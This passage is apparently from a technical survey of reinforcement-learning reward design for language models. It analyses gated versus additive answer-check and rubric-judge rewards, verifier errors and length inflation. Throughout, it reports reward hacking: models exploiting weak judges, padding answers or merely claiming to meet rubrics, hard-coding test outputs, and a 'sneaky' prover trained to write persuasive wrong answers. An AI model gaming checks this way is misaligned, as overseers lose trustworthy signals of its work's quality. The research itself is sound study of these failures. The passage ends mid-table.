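C-GRPO lets wrong answers affect the update in a new way because it divides every rubric score by the highest in the group, which may belong to a wrong answer. Suppose the rubric makes up 40% of the reward, two right answers have rubric scores of 0.4 and 0.2, and two wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.1. The right answers earn rewards of 0.8 and 0.7. If the higher-scoring wrong answer had scored 0.1 instead, the right answers would have earned 1.0 and 0.8.

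The persuasive wrong answer earns nothing, but it halves the reward difference between the two right answers. Taking the maximum over only the right answers would avoid this. Wrong answers would also no longer need to be judged, as they do under the published formula.

### Do wrong answers pick up the style of right ones?

A judge's preferences can affect wrong answers indirectly, through habits that appear in both right and wrong answers. Suppose a habit, such as announcing a final check, raises the judge score by d whether or not the answer is right, and doesn't affect correctness. Under addition, responses with this habit earn wd more on average. Under a hard gate with b = 1 − w, they still earn pwd more on average, where p is the pass rate, because the judge score counts only in right answers.

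The gate therefore weakens the incentive without removing it. At a pass rate of 0.5 it halves the incentive, and at 0.1 it cuts it by 90%. These figures again leave out the division by the standard deviation. The incentive grows as the model improves and p rises. The habit also tends to appear before the final answer, in text that right and wrong responses share, so training can't easily confine it to right responses.

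ReCode's figures on response length suggest that this happens. Its reward model learned to give higher scores to reasoning without redundant steps, and those scores counted toward the reward only when a program passed all its tests. On LiveCodeBench's hard problems, the models trained with and without this process reward each solved 7 of 72, but the average response was 620 tokens with it and 814 without it. Since about nine in ten responses were wrong, most of the difference almost certainly came from wrong ones.

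Tu and colleagues found a larger change in style when they compared two models' answers to 60 AIME problems, using 300 answers per model. One model was trained with the gated reward and hints, and the other was their ordinary GRPO baseline, trained without hints. Neither model was given hints in the test.

| Average per answer | GRPO baseline | Gated reward and hints |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 598 | 1,089 |
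| Step markers | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Intermediate conclusions | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Phrases that state a sub-goal | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Judging by its accuracy, the second model got only about 56 of its 300 answers right. Its wrong answers must have become more structured too, because if they had kept the baseline's style, each right answer would have needed about 15 extra intermediate conclusions to produce the increase in the table.

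The hints may explain much of this, because they were worked solutions and the model could have learned their style directly. Clear steps also may not make a wrong answer more persuasive, since they can make the error easier to find. But a judge that rewards signs of careful work without checking each step would probably score these answers higher than the baseline's.

Shu and colleagues also report that the judge's score for whether the reasoning supports the answer stayed nearly perfect throughout training with their reward, but fell in the later stages with the answer check alone. If these scores are averages over all responses, most wrong answers under their reward must also have followed from their reasoning, or the average would have been lower.

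That may remove a useful warning, because readers can more easily distrust a wrong answer that contradicts its own reasoning than one that follows from a hidden error. A model trained with a gated judge could therefore make fewer mistakes than one trained on the answer check alone, but more convincing ones. The "optimization tax" in *Rubric as Reward* also supports this concern, since training on checkable criteria made the judged qualities worse.

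Earlier research deliberately trained a model to write persuasive wrong answers. In prover-verifier games, a 2024 method, a "helpful" model earns reward for correct solutions that a smaller verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" model earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. As training continued, people working under time limits judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately and the sneaky model's less accurately. Training can therefore increase persuasiveness independently of correctness. But the sneaky model earned reward directly for wrong solutions, so its results are weak evidence of how strong a gate's indirect effect would be.

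The size of that effect probably depends on what the judge rewards by mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues found that models trained against weak judges learned to exploit a few recurring errors. The judges gave full credit for meeting only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, and accepted content only loosely on topic. Stronger judges greatly reduced this exploitation but didn't eliminate it. A model can learn to exploit all of these errors in right answers and then do the same in wrong ones.

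## What still earns reward behind the gate

A hard gate withholds the judge's credit from every answer that fails the check. An answer that passes can still earn that credit with a bad argument or with padding that the judge scores highly. If the check mistakenly accepts a wrong answer, that answer can collect the judge's credit as well. A right answer gets no reward if the check rejects it.

### Right answers with bad reasoning

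One problem in Mang and colleagues' study moves a point through six rounds, each made up of a reflection in the x-axis, a move up by 2, and a reflection in the y-axis. The point ends at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model trained on final answers worked backwards but counted each step as a whole round, so it undid only six steps, or two rounds. Every two rounds return a point to where it started, so undoing two rounds gives the same result as undoing six, and the model's answer of (−7, −1) was correct.

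Under a gate, a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning earns the base reward whatever score the judge gives it. Suppose the base reward b is 0.6 and two of eight answers are right, one with a sound argument (judge score q = 0.9) and one with a flawed argument (q = 0.3). The sound answer gets an advantage of +2.03 and the flawed one +1.38, so the update still strongly reinforces the bad reasoning. If seven of the eight are right, six of them sound and one flawed, the flawed answer's advantage is −0.28.

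The gate therefore discourages bad reasoning mainly on problems the model usually solves, but right answers with bad reasoning are probably most common on hard problems. Lowering the base reward reduces what these answers earn. With b = 0, the flawed answer in the first group gets +0.50 instead of +1.38, though a sound answer that the judge wrongly scores as flawed would lose just as much.

Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse because a guess can pass the gate. If a model knows nothing and guesses among four options, 90% of groups of eight responses contain at least one right answer. If it works out the answer in 20% of attempts and guesses in the rest, it gets 40% right, and half of those are guesses. With ten options, guesses make up 29% of the right answers. When the judge compares these guesses, it is comparing arguments for an option the model picked by chance, and the argument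 that sounds best earns the most reward.

Requiring open-ended answers prevents most lucky guesses, but a model can still recall the answer. When Mang and colleagues tested a model on answering without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 33% to 73% of all problems, depending on the benchmark.

#### Rubrics aimed at the fault

The judge can only mark down flaws it detects. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point rubric for each problem, targeting the faults they had catalogued. A rubric might require the solution to check that a divisor isn't zero, to prove a pattern instead of testing a few cases, or to connect each step to the one before. They instructed Gemini to avoid vague criteria such as "rigor" and to write rubrics that accept any valid method. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to apply the rubrics.

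This judge detected flawed solutions better than the alternatives tested. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flaws a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, was 0.69. A model given only a list of the six fault types scored 0.55, and a general process reward model scored 0.38. But 17.6% of the solutions the rubric judge gave full marks were still flawed, and a gated run with this judge would give those solutions the maximum reward.

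Mang and colleagues also used the judge to train a model. On AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the model trained on final answers found a correct answer to about 58% of problems, but found one with reasoning that Gemini judged sound for only 26.7%. The rubric-trained model reached 84% and 62.6%. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50.

That last figure overstates the improvement because it leaves out flawed solutions that Gemini gave full rubric marks. Human checkers examined a sample of solutions with correct answers and found flaws in 152 of 403 from the answer-trained model (38%) and 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained model (33%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Some of the remaining flaws were minor. For example, the rubric-trained model solved the moving-point problem correctly but made a slip while verifying its result, which still counted as a flaw.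 Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the model wrote out more steps.

In this experiment, the rubric score replaced the answer check, so there was no gate and the model could also learn from good steps in failed attempts. A gated run would use the same rubric only to rank correct answers, and might improve less.

A stricter judge finds more flaws but also rejects more good work. When Gemini looked for faults without a rubric, it flagged 97% of the solutions that people had found flawed, but also 17% (93 of 555) of those they had found sound. Those sound solutions would earn nothing if the judge's verdict could cancel the whole reward, but would keep the base reward if it affected only the judge's share.

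A team can check how far this has gone in a run by regularly having people, or a stronger model with a reference solution, read a sample of correct answers with high judge scores. Pass rates won't show the problem, because these answers all count as successes.

### When the answer check is wrong

*Hybrid Reinforcement* compared checkers on 250 mathematics problems chosen because their answers are hard to check. Half had complicated answer formats, such as lists, intervals and formulas, and half were problems that people judged difficult and a small model almost never solved. Three language models answered each problem, and about half of the 750 responses were right.

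The table includes three rule-based checkers, two of them from verl, an open-source training library. It also includes a language model trained to check answers and a mathematics reward model that accepts any response scoring above a threshold. The last column is calculated from each checker's error rates, assuming that only 5% of responses are right, as on a hard problem.

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong | The same, if 5% of responses are right |
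|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl `math_reward` | 10.1% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 36% |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 44% |
| verl `math_verify` | 68.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained checking model | 49.5% | 6.3% | 10.7% | 71% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 32.3% | 91% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 21.5% | 85% |

The rule-based checkers miss many right answers on these problems but accept few wrong ones, while the reward model at its loosest threshold accepts many wrong ones. The miss rates would be much lower on problems with integer answers. They also depend on the checker's code, and the best rule-based checker recognises almost seven times as many right answers as the worst.

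On hard problems, even a low rate of accepting wrong answers can make a large share of the accepted answers wrong, because so many of the responses are wrong to begin with. The percentages in the last column are uncertain. Only about 360 of the 750 responses were wrong, so the 0.3% in the first row is a single response. The zero in the third row is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%, which would make 18% of accepted answers wrong on the hard problem.

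#### What a missed right answer does to its group

Suppose three of eight answers are right, each with q = 0.9, and the five wrong ones have q = 0.3. The table shows the advantages under a gate with b = 0.6, with and without a miss, and under addition with w = 0.3.

| Response | Gate, no miss | Gate, one miss | Addition, one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | +1.29 | +1.73 | +1.71 |
| Right but missed | — | −0.58 | −0.17 |
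| Wrong | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.65 |

Under the gate, the right answer that the check missed goes from +1.29 to −0.58, so the update discourages it exactly as much as a wrong answer. Addition reduces that penalty by more than two thirds, which is the best argument for addition when the check often misses right answers.

If the checker rejects the only right answer in the group, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens every time if the problem's reference answer is in a form the checker can't match, so the problem looks like one the model can't solve. One sign of this is an answer that keeps appearing in the rejected responses with a high judge score. Someone has to check whether it is a common mistake or a right answer that the checker can't parse, since it may be either.

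If the verifier accepts some answer formats and rejects others, training teaches the model to use the accepted ones. That does little harm when the formats differ only in notation. Accepting a wrong answer is worse, because if it is the only accepted response in a group of 16, it gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a right answer would.

### How much error training tolerates

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes an imperfect check by two rates: the share of right answers it rejects, δ_FN, and the share of wrong ones it accepts, δ_FP. On average, a right answer earns more than a wrong one by

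J = 1 − δ_FN − δ_FP.

The paper analyses how learning changes around a threshold in J. At J = 0, right and wrong answers pass equally often, so the reward contains no information about correctness. The rule-based checkers above range from a J of 0.10 to 0.68, and the reward model at its loosest threshold has a J of 0.45.

By this measure, the loose reward model beats the Math-Verify library, which scores 0.37. But J weights all wrong answers equally. A reward model that accepts 46% of wrong answers is probably more likely to accept the persuasive ones, and a gate that used it would then make them eligible for the judge's bonus too.

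*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* tested both kinds of verifier error on programming tasks by randomly reversing unit-test results. The table shows each run's best average test score.

| Right programs rejected | 5% of wrong programs accepted | 30% accepted | 50% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

The bottom-right figure shows why these seemingly reassuring results need care. With both rates at 50%, the test result is random, yet the model still reached 0.781. Most of that score must have come from something other than learning which programs were right, such as skills the model already had or the penalty for bad formatting. The correctness signal could therefore affect only about 0.11 of the score, and the run with both rates at 30% lost about a fifth of that. All the runs used the same random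 seed, and some differences of 0.01 go in the wrong direction. Using the best score from each run also hides any later decline. The paper warns that the figures don't show whether missed right answers or accepted wrong ones do more harm in general.

The errors were also random, so a model had no way to exploit them. Real checkers make the same mistake whenever the same situation arises. A program that hard-codes the expected outputs, for example, passes weak tests every time.

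#### Errors by the judge

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct evidence on cheap judges, but it tests different errors, namely those real judges make on individual criteria. The researchers trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using rubric scores alone, with no answer check. Three expensive frontier models graded the results.

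An inexpensive judge could do almost as well as any other. The best compromise, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average one point out of 100 below the best judge in each comparison and captured 95% of the available improvement. Grading 1,000 medical responses with it cost about $0.45, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6 under a more careful procedure. But Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the training results. A rule that chose the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy, or the cheapest overall if none reached 80%, captured only 46% of the improvement on the full set of medical questions.

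Agreement with the frontier models didn't reliably predict which judge would work. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and the untrained Qwen3 8B both had agreement scores of about 0.76. Training Qwen3 8B with Gemma as the judge improved it, but training it with the untrained Qwen3 8B as the judge made it worse. The smallest model ended up well below its starting point when trained with a judge whose agreement score was 0.54.

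In a gated run, errors on rubric criteria can only change the order of accepted answers and the size of their rewards, so there is reason to expect the run to tolerate a cheap judge at least as well. The study's results don't support using a cheap answer check, which decides whether a response gets any reward. The study also didn't specifically test whether the models learned to exploit their judges.

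#### Repairing the check

The easiest fix is to choose problems and answer formats that a program can compare reliably, as DAPO did with its integer answers. A team can also run several candidate checkers on the same few hundred responses and read the ones on which the checkers disagree.

Another option is to recheck rejected answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a lightweight appeals step during training to estimate how often the check rejects correct answers, then adjust the update for the estimated errors. Two forms of adjustment improved reasoning under artificial and real checker errors, and one of them was more stable when errors were frequent.

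Rewarding an answer that wins its appeal is riskier than using appeals for an estimate. Suppose the best rule-based checker above screens groups of 16 answers, and the trained checking model rechecks every rejected answer on appeal. If their errors are independent and half of all answers are right, appeals lead to reward for about 1.25 more right answers and 0.5 more wrong ones per group. If only 5% are right, appeals add about 0.13 right answers and almost one wrong one.

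It is safer for a successful appeal to remove the response from the update. Liu and colleagues do this when two judges disagree, giving the response the group's mean reward so that its advantage is zero. Training then stops discouraging correct answers that the verifier missed, but it doesn't reinforce them or persuasive wrong answers.

### Length, completeness and matching the rubric

A model can also raise the judge score of a right answer by including more of what the rubric lists. Mahmoud and colleagues found that this can make responses worse even when the judge applies the rubric well. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two judges, to score its responses. Three frontier models then compared the trained model's responses with those of the untrained model.

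The three models preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% when they judged without it. They also rated each quality from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
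| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. These inclusion criteria made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly. Safety disclaimers showed the largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

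Responses also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Longer responses contained more claims and therefore more false ones, although the proportion of false claims didn't clearly rise as the model met more criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues present these as correlations and trained each configuration only once.

#### What carries over to a gated run

These runs had no answer check, so part of the decline in factual correctness could come from responses whose main conclusion was wrong. A gate would give those responses no reward. But it checks only the final answer, so an accepted response can contain other false statements without affecting c.

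In the sodium bicarbonate example, suppose two responses both recommend the right dose. The short one omits the explanation of partial correction and the optional point, so it scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. The long one includes both and scores 1, but makes a false statement on a side issue that no criterion covers. With b = 0.6, their rewards are 0.92 and 1. In a group with three of each and two wrong answers, the short responses get an advantage of +0.49 and the long ones +0.67. If the group has four of each and no wrong answers, the short responses get −1 and the long ones +1, because dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small differences.

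The gate protects better in mathematics than in medicine, since a false step in mathematics often leads to a wrong final answer. But it doesn't protect against padding added after the answer is settled. Length isn't a sign of quality in mathematics either. Mang and colleagues found that longer solutions were somewhat less likely to be both right and sound (correlation −0.24).

Behind the gate, a response can also earn rubric credit by merely claiming to have met the rubric. The response that only described a Boltzmann derivation could have earned the full bonus if its final formula had been correct.

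The gate adds one constraint on length that Mahmoud and colleagues' runs lacked. A response that hits the token limit before giving its answer fails the check and earns nothing. This constraint only matters near the limit, so most responses may already be far longer than they need to be by the time the pass rate falls.

#### Reducing the inflation

The choice of judge has a large effect on answer length. Liu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with different judges and the same medical rubrics, then tested it with a limit of about 1,000 tokens.

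| Judge or change | Score | Responses of 4,000 characters or more |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.266 | 4.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.208 | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.310 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a length penalty | 0.314 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, training few parameters | 0.295 | 1.4% |

GPT-OSS-120B, the judge that agreed closely with frontier models in Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, produced the most inflation here. The model trained with it probably scored low because the token limit cut off its long responses. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, no judge's model scored below 0.296. A judge can evidently be accurate on single criteria and still reward length.

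The length penalty nearly eliminated long responses without lowering the score. LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, had a similar effect on length. In a gated run, the penalty should apply only to correct answers, as with GDPO's gated length reward.

The rubric can also give more weight to what a response should leave out, such as false statements, repetition and claims about its own quality. Mahmoud and colleagues propose testing this but haven't done so. Their results suggest it won't be simple, since the criteria against false statements and unwanted content already in their rubrics hardly changed the model's behaviour.

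The paper offers two measures of whether a rising judge score reflects better responses. One has three stronger judges regrade the criteria for which a response has gained credit since the last checkpoint. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. This measure finds judge errors, but it can't detect the inflation in the table of qualities above, because those responses did meet more of the criteria.

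The other measure needs no outside judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the software compares how probable those responses are with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In the four main runs, the gap tracked the stronger judges' rubric scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and with the weak judge it stopped shrinking mid-training while the training reward kept rising. It too measures only progress on the rubric, so a team also has to compare right answers from before and after training without showing the judge the rubric.

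## Hard problems: how much signal the gate removes and ways to get it back

When the model rarely solves a problem, a hard gate removes almost all of the judge's signal, because the judge affects the update only in groups with at least two correct answers.

### Counting the lost groups

| Pass rate p | Group size G | No right answer | One right answer | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 92.3% | 7.5% | 0.3% |
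| 0.01 | 16 | 85.1% | 13.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 8 | 66.3% | 27.9% | 5.7% |
| 0.05 | 16 | 44.0% | 37.1% | 18.9% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.4% | 3.1% | 96.5% |
| 0.5 | 16 | below 0.01% | 0.02% | 99.97% |

The gate loses signal only in comparison with addition. When the answer check is the only reward, all-wrong groups also have zero advantages, so switching from that to a gate loses no signal and adds some in the groups in the last column. Switching from addition to a gate removes the judge's ranking of wrong answers everywhere, including in all-wrong groups, where it was the only signal.

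Group size also affects how much signal remains. A batch of 1,600 responses makes 200 groups of eight or 100 groups of 16. At a pass rate of 0.05, about 67 of the groups of eight contain at least one right answer, and 11 contain two or more. For the groups of 16, the figures are 56 and 19. Larger groups therefore give the judge more chances to compare right answers, but fewer groups get a training signal from the answer check.

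All-wrong groups are common in real training. In *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), nearly 45% of groups of 16 responses were all wrong early in training, and about 35% still were at the end. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, every response scored zero on 41.7% of the problems in MATH, a standard competition set, and 79.2% of those in the harder DAPO set. One pass of training lowered these shares only to 39.3% and 77.5%.

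The model could probably have solved some of those problems. A model that fails every attempt on 41.7% of problems can't average more than 58.3%, but Tu and colleagues measured 75.7% for the same model on MATH-500, which comes from the same collection. A length limit may have cut off some correct answers, or the check may have been unable to read their format. Agrawal and colleagues' smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was limited to 512 tokens per response in training. Raising such a limit or repairing the check recovers signal without involving a judge.

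### Protection and cost come from the same groups

On problems the model often solves, a gate and addition give similar advantages. In the mixed group from the first example, addition with w = 0.3 gives A, B, C and D advantages of +1.17, +0.78, −0.74 and −1.21. A gate with b = 0.7, which gives the judge the same weight among right answers, gives +1.16, +0.83, −0.99 and −0.99. Both rules reinforce the right answers, A and B, and discourage the wrong ones, C and D. When every answer in a group is right, the two rules give identical advantages.

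The rules behave differently when right answers are scarce. At w = 0.3, addition can reinforce a persuasive wrong answer in a group of eight with at most one right answer. Such groups make up 3.5% of all groups of eight at a pass rate of 0.5, and 94% at a pass rate of 0.05.

At modest judge weights, the gate's benefit and harm both occur in all-wrong groups, where it stops persuasive wrong answers from gaining but also stops nearly correct attempts from gaining. Changing b doesn't help, because b only affects right answers. Lowering w under addition isn't a compromise either, because w cancels in all-wrong groups when the run divides by the standard deviation.

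The lost signal is useful if the judge gives higher scores to wrong answers that are closer to a solution, because the gate then removes guidance on the problems that need it most. If the judge ranks wrong answers by presentation instead, the signal would only have taught the model to present its answers better.

### Does a higher score mean a nearer miss?

A direct test would cut off wrong attempts partway, have the model finish each one many times, and check whether those with high judge scores led to correct answers more often. On a problem with a pass rate of 0.01, this would take hundreds of continuations per attempt. These papers use less direct measurements.

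*Hybrid Reinforcement*, from researchers at Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measures how well a mathematics reward model separates right answers from wrong ones within a group. It uses AUROC, the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across groups, the mean was 0.79 and the median 0.92, though 13.7% of groups fell between 0.4 and 0.6. These are good results, but they come from groups with at least one right answer. A judge could recognise correct solutions well and still rank wrong ones by how polished they are.

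The judge is also likely to be weakest on hard problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that a process reward model's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on olympiad problems and DAPO problems, where many correct solutions received low scores.

They also compared high-scoring and low-scoring wrong answers from a model trained only on the process scores. The high-scoring ones were generally longer and had more steps. The words that distinguished them were mostly stylistic and structural, and showed no sign of better mathematics. This comparison comes closest to answering the question, but the model had already learned to get high scores from the judge, so an untrained model's wrong answers might look different.

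Training on a judge's scores can break whatever link they had to correctness at the start. In another of their tests, a model trained on one process reward model's overall score averaged 0.51 from that judge but 0.03 from a second one. Just 1.7% of its answers were right, so both averages mostly describe wrong answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* reports a faster version of the same failure. When a reward model's score was the only reward on problems with hard-to-check answers, the average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100.

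Xie and colleagues found that half the steps in failed attempts were correct, so there is still something to learn from them. It is unclear whether a judge can find it. In Tu and colleagues' comparison of gates, addition differed from the hard gate mainly in ranking pairs of wrong proofs, and that ranking brought no visible benefit. However, a training result in *Hybrid Reinforcement* suggests that ranking wrong attempts can help.

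### Ranking wrong answers below right ones

The method in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, called HERO, keeps the judge's order among wrong answers but confines it to a narrow band below the right ones. If s is the reward model's score, the reward is

wrong answers: r = −α + 2α(s − s_min)/(s_max − s_min)

right answers: r = 1 − β + 2β(s − s_min)/(s_max − s_min).

The lowest and highest scores, s_min and s_max, come from the group's wrong answers in the first line and from its right answers in the second. For problems with easily checked answers, α and β are both 0.05, so wrong answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05.

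HERO never rewards a wrong answer more than a right one, but a wrong answer can still get a positive advantage. In the all-wrong example, HERO turns judge scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into rewards of 0.05, 0, −0.033 and −0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the band's width, just as it cancelled w, so the advantages are +1.53, +0.22, −0.65 and −1.09, exactly as under addition.

The narrow band does help in groups where most answers are wrong. In the group of eight from the discussion of addition, which has one right answer, the persuasive wrong answer gets +0.25 under addition at w = 0.3. Under the narrow band, it gets −0.11 when α and β are both 0.05, and +0.15 when both are 0.1, the setting for problems with hard-to-check answers.

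If the run doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the best-judged answer in the all-wrong group of four gets only +0.058 at α = 0.05. But HERO always rescales the scores to fill the band, so a lead of 0.001 in judge score gets as much as a lead of 0.6.

#### What HERO gained

The team trained two models on 2,000 mathematics problems at a time and tested them on two sets of problems with hard-to-check answers. A GPT-4-series model compared each final answer with the reference answer. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

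| Model and training problems | Reward model alone | Answer check alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B, easy to check | 28.7 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, hard to check | 30.9 | 27.8 | 34.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, mixed | 30.1 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

HERO came first in all six settings. Its lead over the answer check ranged from 2.3 to 9.2 points, and the most quoted figure, 66.3, is the best case. A better answer check could also have produced part of that lead. When a 7-billion-parameter language model checked answers instead of a program, with no reward model, Qwen3-4B reached 62.5 after training on the same easy-to-check problems and 63.3 after training on the mixed ones.

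The ablation on wrong answers is the best evidence that their order carries information. Ranking only the wrong answers scored 61.4 on easy-to-check tests and 68.4 on hard-to-check ones, compared with 59.4 and 62.2 for what appears to be ranking only the right answers. This suggests that the judge helped more among wrong answers than among right ones, while gating is based on the opposite assumption.

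HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. That raised the two results from 60.8 to 62.0 and from 69.4 to 73.2. But in the formula, the weight multiplies every reward in a group by the same number, so dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it. The software may apply the weight after the division or skip the division, and if it does neither, the gain is chance. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one made little difference (62.8 and 71.4).

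An appendix compares HERO with a weighted sum of the answer check and the judge's score, giving the answer check a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The weighted sum scored between 55.9 and 58.7 on easy-to-check tests, where HERO scored 62.0. On hard-to-check tests it scored between 60.2 and 61.4, against 73.2 for HERO. The 73.2 is HERO's result on one of the two hard-to-check sets, where the answer check alone scored 61.0, so adding the judge's score did about as well as using no judge.

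This comparison can't show that HERO handles all-wrong groups better, because both rules give those groups the same advantages. The difference must come from elsewhere, such as mixed groups or the extra weighting. The reward model's scores can also reach 30 or more, so if the team added them without rescaling, they could outweigh the check even when the check's nominal weight was 0.9.

#### The reply about missed right answers

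*Hybrid Reinforcement* defends giving credit to rejected answers on the grounds that some of them are correct. The check rejects many correct answers in unusual formats, and the reward model can give those answers more credit than the other rejected ones.

This defence is strong when a group fails because its answers are hard to check, but weak when the problem itself is hard to solve. Suppose the check recognises 68.4% of right answers, as the best program did in the paper's comparison of checkers, and its misses are independent. If the model is right half the time, 89% of fully rejected groups of eight contain at least one missed right answer. If it is right 5% of the time, the share is only 12%. The defence hardly applies to integer answers, because a check rarely misses a right one.

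### Calling the judge only when every answer is wrong

VeriGate, by Agrawal and colleagues, reverses the gate by using a process reward model only when every answer in a group is wrong. In those groups, the process reward model alone sets the advantages. When a group has both right and wrong answers, the answer check alone sets them. Groups with only right answers have no effect.

The process reward model grades each step. Each step's credit is its own grade plus the grades of all later steps in the response. The method then subtracts the average credit over all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation.

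Crediting each step with the sum of its own grade and all later grades favours long responses. Suppose one wrong response has six mediocre steps graded 0.5 each, and another has two strong steps graded 0.9 each. The opening step gets a credit of 3.0 in the first response and 1.8 in the second. If these two responses make up the whole group, the opening steps get advantages of +1.70 and +0.19. Cheng and colleagues found that crediting steps this way in every group made training collapse almost immediately.

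Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if every credit for a problem is increased by the same number or multiplied by the same positive number, and they argue that this prevents a common form of reward hacking. The proof doesn't cover bias in the grades themselves. If a polished style adds 0.1 to every grade, the first step of a ten-step response gains 1.0 in credit, while the first step of a two-step response gains 0.2.

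The method did well in practice. The table averages the published scores of the 1.5-billion-parameter model over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answer check, DAPO | 24.6% |
| Answer check, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| One process score per response, all groups | 10.0% |
| One process score per response, all-wrong groups only | 26.7% |
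| VeriGate's step credit, all groups | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Using the process reward model in every group hurt performance badly, and restricting it to all-wrong groups prevented this. The gain over using the answer check alone is less certain. VeriGate beat GRPO by 3.0 points and Dr. GRPO by 1.2, but more than two thirds of the lead over GRPO came from one benchmark. With the larger model, VeriGate averaged 43.6% and GRPO 42.0%.

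The judge's signal doesn't seem to have helped with the hard problems that motivated its use. Agrawal and colleagues also trained the smaller model only on 2,969 MATH problems that it had failed on every attempt. The share of right answers on such problems stayed close to zero, with or without the judge. But across the six benchmarks, the model averaged 24.7% with VeriGate and 14.9% with the answer check alone. The model may have learned general habits from the judge's signal, such as reaching an answer within the length limit, that helped on easier problems.

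VeriGate also produced far fewer high-scoring wrong answers than training on one process score per response. On these hard problems, the process reward model supplied nearly all of the signal for both methods, so the improvement probably came from crediting each step separately.

### Pushing wrong answers down without reinforcing any

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the baseline subtracted from each reward instead of the reward itself. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. CoRPO subtracts either that mean or the lowest reward that counts as correct, whichever is higher, so an incorrect answer can't get a positive advantage. In one early batch of ordinary GRPO training, 18% of the responses were incorrect but got a positive advantage.

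The test used an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to rate pairs of candidate solutions. A rule compared the ratings with the known right answer, so the test involved no rubric judge. The new baseline slightly lowered accuracy on the kind of task used in training and raised it elsewhere. After training on code, the model scored 65.5% on code, compared with 67.1% for GRPO, and 61.7% on mathematics, compared with 60.2%. After training on mathematics, the gain on code was only 0.2 points.

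Two other methods make all wrong answers less likely without ranking them or using a judge. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary response with the top reward to every group before computing advantages. *Know What You Know* (2026) gives each response in an all-wrong group a base advantage of −1, then scales it by how uncertain the model was.

The table applies these methods to the all-wrong example. For CoRPO, the rewards are calculated by addition with w = 0.3, the threshold is 0.7 (the lowest reward a correct answer can earn), and there is no division by the standard deviation.

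| Method | Advantages, best-judged answer first |
|---|---|
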